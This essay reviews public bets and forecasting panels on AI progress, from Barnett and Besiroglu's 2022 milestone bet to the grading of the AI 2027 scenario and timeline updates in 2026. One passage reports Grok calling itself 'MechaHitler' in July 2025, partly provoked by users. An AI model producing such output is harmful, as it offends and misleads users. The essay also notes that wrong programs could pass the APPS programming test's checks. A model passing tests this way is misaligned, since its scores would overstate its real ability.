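In April 2022, a post on LessWrong estimated a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline. This is the bet that included the dishwashing robot.

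Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the version that ran to 1 January 2026, at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the version that ran to 1 January 2030, and risked $1,500 to win $500. To break even on average, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning the first bet and a 25% chance of winning the second. Barnett told readers at the time that he expected to lose the second bet but thought it worth taking at those odds.

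A commenter objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it responded to. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of danger has no obvious reason to give the milestones the 75% chance that Helm-Burger needed. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should expect them to be easy to reach. Helm-Burger seems to have agreed, and said he was betting only on "frightening progress" towards an AI that could rapidly improve itself.

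| Event | What Barnett said about it later in 2022 | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing alone scores 25% | Passed on average, but the terms required every subject |
| A training run worth $1 billion at cloud prices, or one using over 10³⁰ operations | A few more years of the existing trend would do it | Unclear, since companies rarely publish such costs |
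| Over 90% on the MATH problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Passed |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Wrong programs could pass its checks | Passed, by most counts |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Passed in July 2025 |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably at near-human speed | "I still suspect we were fundamentally right" | Not done |
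| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime | Not shown |

Two events were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose, and the MATH score and the Olympiad medal make two without any argument over the rest. The pattern within the list is more informative than the result. AI passed the tests that a computer can sit and failed the ones that need a machine to work in a kitchen or on a road. With a separate even bet on each event, Barnett and Besiroglu would have won the last two. (One reader did ask why the driving item named Tesla when a rival such as Waymo might get there first.)

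Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded before the deadline. Barnett did so on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu in December that year. Barnett had already said he dreaded years of people declaring victory early.

His explanation changed over the first year. When a Google model's score on MATH jumped in the summer of 2022, he cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which were his break-even points. He had just downloaded the problems for the first time and found many of them simple. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. He wrote that his main lesson was that the test was easy, not that language models were good at mathematics. He was admitting that he had bet on a test without reading it, though the explanation also sounds like an excuse. Later that year he went through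 all seven items and was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about nearly every one.

By 2023, Barnett also expected AI to progress faster than he had before. Over about two years, his median date for AI that does very well in university exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from around 2070 to 2047. A reader commenting on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer thought he should have updated further. The reader argued that the bet had tested whether danger was three to seven years away, and that since Barnett had lost, he should now believe it was. Barnett disagreed and said his basic model hadn't changed. He still saw a wide gap between doing well on tests and changing the world, with delays from regulation, war and other causes in between.

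The arithmetic supports Barnett. He had thought his chance of winning the 2026 bet was only slightly better than even, so he gave losing a probability of nearly 50%. Even if a rival had been certain that Barnett would lose, the result would favor the rival's view by a Bayes factor of little more than 2. Someone who gave the alarming view 10% beforehand should have raised that to about 18%.

### Litt concedes three years early

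Besiroglu took the other side in his next well-known bet. On 9 March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked inflated claims about AI in a thread on X. He thought models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner, and bet $250 against Litt's $750 that it would happen by 2030. At those odds, the bet was worth taking for Besiroglu if he thought the chance was above 25%, and for Litt if he thought it was lower.

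*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. By March 2030, AI must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025. It must do so without detailed mathematical guidance and with no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge. He said during the negotiation that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by the deadline, but was unlikely to produce one by itself.

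Eleven months later, Litt expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him saying that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and that this had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content. Each of his recorded claims had been cautious enough to defend, but readers would have come away thinking AI had further to go than it did.

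He conceded in early August 2026, just after OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems. In *1st August 2026*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI chose problems with no progress on their main question for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000, a fiftieth of what the bet allowed. Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

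No AI had published a paper in the *Annals* when Litt conceded. He told Be Giant that the condition "still has not happened", but he conceded because he expected it to happen very soon. As the judge, he could have kept his $750 until 2030 without breaking any rule. His concession no longer looked early a month later, when, as Todd reported, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

Litt says he was wrong to expect slower progress and to expect AI to do mathematics in a more human way. In 2025 the models already had far more knowledge than any mathematician. A person with that knowledge would almost certainly have been doing excellent work, so he concluded that the models lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be much easier to acquire than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with strengths no human has.

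He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now says is "definitely not true". In August 2026 he thought AI's best work covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do and the models still lacked many human skills. In February he had wondered whether a model could invent an important new concept, ask the right question or find a fruitful analogy between distant subjects. He saw nothing mystical in those skills that would prevent AI from ever acquiring them. So he gave up his view of the pace of progress but kept part of his view of what was missing, though the bet's wording had not separated the two.

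### Caplan's midterms

Barnett had bet on faster AI progress even before he conceded the bet about milestones. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's midterm exam in labour economics. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that new technologies overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. He and Barnett bet $500 at even odds.

By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses and grade them as he grades his students. Barnett, who paid his $500 at the start, wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. If he thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one.

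GPT-4 appeared two months later, and one of Caplan's readers gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have placed fourth in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett tried to mark as Caplan would and also arrived at an A, but he warned that the margin was too small for him to be sure of winning. Caplan suspected that the training data included his blog post with the answers, until several friends who knew the field assured him that it didn't. That autumn he gave GPT-4 a new exam and reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A.

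Caplan's comments on the first A make it possible to estimate how much he changed his mind. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he would have expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. An AI with a 50% chance of an A on each of six independent exams would get at least five As 11% of the time. After the test, he gave himself only a 10% to 15% chance of winning, by luck, which fits an AI with about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. A single test had therefore raised his implied estimate of Barnett's chance of winning from about 11% to between 85% and 90%. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He still declined to concede, and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe.

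Caplan changed his mind further and faster than most people who lost bets in this dispute, but mainly about exams. He called AI the exception that proves the rule about overhyped technology, yet he still took the sceptic's side against Karnofsky, and in 2026 he still scoffed at the idea that AI would end the world. These positions are consistent, since Caplan has long argued that students learn little of use to employers. When the bet was made, a reader applied that argument to AI, joking that studies find little overlap between what AIs do in school and what they need on the job.

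### Five pictures

In 2022, image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought the problem was fundamental to how these systems work and that truly solving it would require something close to human-level AI.

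They bet $100 each. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the five prompts, which include a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and a woman with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

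| Date | System | Who scored it | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge, a data-labelling company | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

The scores from September 2022 show why a bettor shouldn't judge his own images. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory based on images that Surge's professional graders mostly failed. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball, which was supposed to be red, was orange. He withdrew the claim. In late 2024, a forum user counted four successes in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, while Alexander gave the same model three. By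 June 2025 there was little left to dispute, although Gwern had to allow for a yellow tint to count the basketball as red.

Vitor lost the bet, but he would have won if it had ended in January 2024. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that forecasters gave a 90% chance to a win in 2023, but no model won that year.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Image models of the time often refused to draw people, so Alexander had let robots stand in for them. In his account of the bet, Alexander wrote that he and Vitor had agreed on this. He later accepted Vitor's criticism and apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

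Alexander also drew a much broader conclusion from his win, that "real understanding" is only the matching of deeper patterns and that AI keeps learning to match them. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but called it a stupid bet, because a company can train a model to handle any five prompts that have been public for three years. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander replied that the model did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty, and that his original post had included a harder prompt that the model got wrong.

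The bet tests Vitor's view much better than it tests Marcus's. If getting these pictures right had required something close to human-level AI, as Vitor claimed, models would have been very unlikely to get five out of five within three years, so the result counts heavily against his claim. Marcus expected models to master particular prompts but keep failing at more complicated ones, so the result is about as probable on his view as on Alexander's (a Bayes factor close to 1).

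### What the losers changed their minds about

| Bet | Odds or credences | Result | What the loser revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky: AI wins Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 8% against 16%, no money | Gold in July 2025 | Speed and takeoff, by amounts he had published in advance |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two takers: at least two of seven milestones by 2026 or 2030 | Even odds for 2026, 3:1 for 2030 | Both conceded in 2023 | Speed. Barnett moved his date for radical change from about 2070 to 2047 |
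| Litt and Besiroglu: AI writes *Annals*-quality papers by March 2030 | $750 against $250 | Litt conceded in August 2026 | Speed, and which abilities mathematics needs |
| Caplan and Barnett: AI gets an A on five of six exams by January 2029 | $500 each | Still open, though Caplan expects to lose | The exams, and his trust in base rates |
| Vitor and Alexander: AI gets three of five pictures right by June 2025 | $100 each | Alexander won | Conceded the pictures |

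These bettors responded to losing better than Ehrlich and Ellsaesser, who had dismissed their losses. Litt and Barnett explained their mistakes in detail, and Besiroglu put money on the opposite side. But these revisions all concern what AI can do or how soon. None of the five bets was about whether AI is dangerous, and nothing the losers said afterwards suggests that losing changed how much they feared it.

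These bettors had all come to expect fast AI progress, but they disagreed about whether to welcome it. Litt said that it was probably better for science that he had lost, and that mathematics might be at the start of an amazing period of growth. Besiroglu went on to co-found Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI. One of the two people who had beaten him and Barnett in 2023 took the early payment as bad news. That winner planned to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research, but reserved the right to return it if the world took an unexpected turn for the better.

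The side that expected faster progress won four of the five bets and is well ahead in the fifth. This is evidence about the speed of progress, but these are bets that people remember, not a random sample. Winners tend to publicize their bets, and Alexander wrote two blog posts about the same $100 bet. The bets are also not independent, because Barnett and Besiroglu account for three of the five between them.

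Timing also skews the count. As in Moll and MacAskill's bet, only the side that bets on an event happening can win before the deadline. If 20 five-year bets start on the same day, each side is due to win ten, and the events are spread evenly over the five years, then halfway through the faster side will have won about five and the slower side none. Timing can't explain the whole count, because the faster side also won the Olympiad and image bets and the 2026 version of the milestones, which have all reached their deadlines. It does apply to Litt's bet, which runs until 2030, and Caplan's, which runs until 2029.

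Many forecasts of fast progress also fail without ever becoming bets. Marcus would have won a bet against Musk's forecast for 2025, but Musk never answered him. Vitor's original challenge to Alexander included a 2020 remark that GPT-like models would have about 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by around 2022. No such model appeared, but nobody had bet on it, so it isn't on any list of bets that Alexander lost.

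## How panels' recorded forecasts have turned out

A forecasting panel avoids much of the selection that skews the record of famous bets, because its organisers write the questions, everyone answers the same ones, and the record includes wrong forecasts as well as right ones. Panellists also give an exact probability for each event. With dozens of questions and hundreds of people, researchers can test whether those who forecast the near future well agree about the long-term risks.

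### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it equals (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 on that question, because AI did win gold. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 whether or not AI won gold.

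The formula rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

A good score requires both calibration and resolution, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains in its instructions to language models. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 20% likely, about 20% of them happen. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a city where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10%" every morning has perfect calibration and a respectable score of 0.09, but no resolution, because the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days.

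### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

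According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups discussed the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewards for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

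Months of argument did not bring the two sides together on AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. (The institute later recruited people with sharply opposed views for a study of what might change their minds, and found a far wider gap over AI-caused existential catastrophe, 20% against 0.12%.)

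The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of the results were about how well AI did on tests, including QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Bayes factor for the experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
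| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress. If these were four yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score would be 0.82 for the superforecasters' probabilities and 0.58 for the experts'. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, though nobody could have known in advance to do that on only these four.

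The experts' view of the pace of AI clearly did better. All four results came from the same surge in language models. Counting them as little more than one surprise, with a Bayes factor of 3 or 4, would take an undecided onlooker to 75% to 80% confidence in the experts' view, though only on the speed of progress. Multiplying the four separate Bayes factors would give about 65, or 98% confidence, but that assumes the results were independent.

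By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

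The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. Many of the questions suited such formulas because they asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result still weakens the case for settling arguments about AI by appealing to expertise.

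### Accuracy and beliefs about danger

The institute also found that participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100.

Knowing who forecast well up to 2025 therefore gives almost no help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. Superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts in this tournament, which weakens the case for trusting the lower number on the basis of superforecasters' track record.

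The test could easily have missed a real connection, though. With 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. Individual scores on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of AI risk is 0.3, and skill explains a quarter of the variation in scores. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is at the limit of what the tournament could detect. Most of the questions also weren't about AI, so the overall score wouldn't show whether someone was an excellent judge of language models but a poor judge of hydrogen prices.

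A larger group with a narrower set of questions produced a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. However, this compares people by their views on timing rather than risk, and few in the group thought AI was safe.

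The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor is 9 in favour of the experts' view, and if he doesn't, it is 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters'. Other questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force, and software's share of the American economy.

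These questions will measure individual skill better because they cover eight years instead of three and more of them concern AI. If the most accurate forecasters then share a view about 2100, that will be stronger evidence than the result from 2025. But the AI questions are still mostly about speed and economic effect. Nearly everyone gave existential catastrophe by 2030 a very low probability, so if none happens, almost everyone will score well on that question.

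### Newer panels

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions each month to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The three-year survey, described in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, also covers the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were deeply divided. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

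Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with events up to October 2026. One of the measures, FrontierMath, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Another comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems and estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

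| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% task length | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
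| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in a separate survey in December 2024: median date about 2054 | September 2026 |

LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A result in 2026 doesn't make that forecast wrong, but few of the experts can have expected one so early. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

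The clearest case of a panel underestimating progress comes from programming. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing on 20 December 2025, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one, so the jump was smaller than it looks from the percentages. The forecast was still much too low.

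By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that someone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor collected public statements about that year and found that most had overestimated AI, nearly the opposite of Todd's verdict. Aidan McLau, for example, had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, though an AI system solved one nine months after his deadline. Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Todd looked mostly at panels, where cautious people have to answer too, so both verdicts can be right.

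Forecasts also lag less when forecasters look only a year ahead and follow AI closely. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters predicted a best score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual) and too high on a test of fixing real software bugs (88% predicted, 81% actual).

The same survey includes some of the few scored questions about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI publishes a framework that rates how far its models could help cause serious harm. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance of the same rise for models acting on their own. Both happened. So did a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that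 a model could give meaningful help to someone who had basic training. OpenAI then dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

These results still mainly concern what models can do. A higher rating means that a model could help someone build a weapon, and an accelerationist could have predicted that rating while expecting OpenAI's safeguards to work. OpenAI also assigns the ratings itself, and some forecasters had expected it to avoid raising them.

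### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario Pinker quoted against Alexander, contains enough numbers for its authors to grade it. In Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's own scenario with what happened. For each number in the scenario, it calculates how fast events moved relative to the forecast. A pace of 50% means that something the scenario has happening in six months took a year. The paper puts the overall pace at about 65%. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Scores on a software engineering test were far behind.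 The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

The overall figure depends on how the grader averages. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first, which gave a lower figure. One prediction has two grades because a graph published with the scenario contained an error. METR's measure of task length was moving at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in the authors' underlying model.

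By August the same group put the pace at 70% to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that events had sped up. The scenario's least accurate prediction was about how much the public would care about AI. It also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by then.

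None of these grades tests the scenario's central warning, because its catastrophe comes after AI systems have taken over AI research, which had not happened when its authors graded it. The early chapters do describe how well companies control their models, but much of this was already true in April 2025, as the authors say. One of the few real tests was a prediction that models in everyday use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The grading lists this as a possible counterexample, but the authors couldn't decide how much it counted because users had partly provoked it.

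### Paired predictions for 2026

The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) took a simpler approach in *Hurtling through 2026*. In January its author named two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the first by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the second. The author checked these forecasts on 13 August, with two AI models helping to look for evidence.

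| Area | 80% task | Position in August | 20% task | Position in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* or something similar as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
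| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done, with perfect scores overall | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

These probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August, with more than four months left, it had definitely completed two, probably a third and arguably a fourth. The author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, while logistics and video were about on schedule.

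The paper was hard to score because AI systems had proved or refuted more than a dozen open questions in a couple of months, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write it up alone. The author had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

In the same January post, the author had also forecast much larger events, such as AI replacing all the technical staff at a leading company. The author did not automatically raise those probabilities after seeing the August results, noting that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so quick progress on them may not carry over to the rest of a job. Planning the wedding, for example, requires no skill unusual for a planner, but it takes months and depends on replies from caterers.

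### Abilities and the economy

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. AI has still not greatly changed GDP or employment, as Todd and most of the other forecasters expected.

This is only weak evidence for the progress sceptics' view. In 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. People who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress therefore gave similar probabilities to a normal economy in 2026, so the Bayes factor between them is close to 1. GDP also changes slowly, and the tournament's simple formulas did well on slow-moving quantities.

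The exception is revenue, which forecasters underestimated. Epoch AI's forecasters thought OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even so, it was too small to show up clearly in a country's total output.

Those forecasters also overestimated public worry. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake. Both sets of forecasters were worried about AI themselves, and may have expected other people to share that worry sooner.

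Part of the gap between test scores and economic effect may come from the tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI and finds that it handles much shorter tasks at those companies than METR's chart implies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart or *AI 2027* would predict. Rob Wiblin, who presents the *80,000 Hours* podcast, gives one reason in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). METR bases its task lengths on people it hires who have never seen the code before, so a task it labels as ten hours might take an employee who works on that code every day only one.

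### Who moved their dates in 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that by May, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier. Wiblin had just finished a video explaining why experts expected AGI later than before when new coding agents shifted sentiment back towards earlier dates. He called the video possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

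The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has left the most detailed record of how its forecasts changed. Its dates moved later over 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. The group tracks two milestones. A company with the first, an "automated coder", would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with the second, a "superhuman AI researcher", would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it.

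| Date of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the change mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo was also impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The three were encouraged that all the methods gave similar dates.

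Less than three months later they changed their forecasts again, and by more. On 5 November METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The researchers estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

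A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model is good evidence against the model, provided the result is right. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, and a figure near the bottom of that range would be much weaker evidence against the model. Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Critics also pointed out that METR can do such work only with Anthropic's cooperation.

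Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new dates were closer to the truth but had come months late. In his account of the METR report, he notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting. If he is right that the evidence was already public, part of the November change corrected an earlier misreading of it.

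These revisions all changed the dates in the forecasts. They alarmed the authors because the authors already believed that companies were not on track to align such systems. The METR report led them to expect such systems sooner, but it did not test whether companies were on track to align them.

The new forecasts will be hard to check if people act on them. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for such a slowdown in the same post. If companies or governments do slow down and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition wasn't met.

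Christiano, who took the more cautious side of the 2022 Olympiad bet, now sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Forecasts of danger rarely have a deadline, and this one's is May 2027, but he gave no probability. If he meant 20% and neither event happens by then, the Bayes factor in favour of someone who thought the risk negligible would be only 1/0.8, or 1.25.

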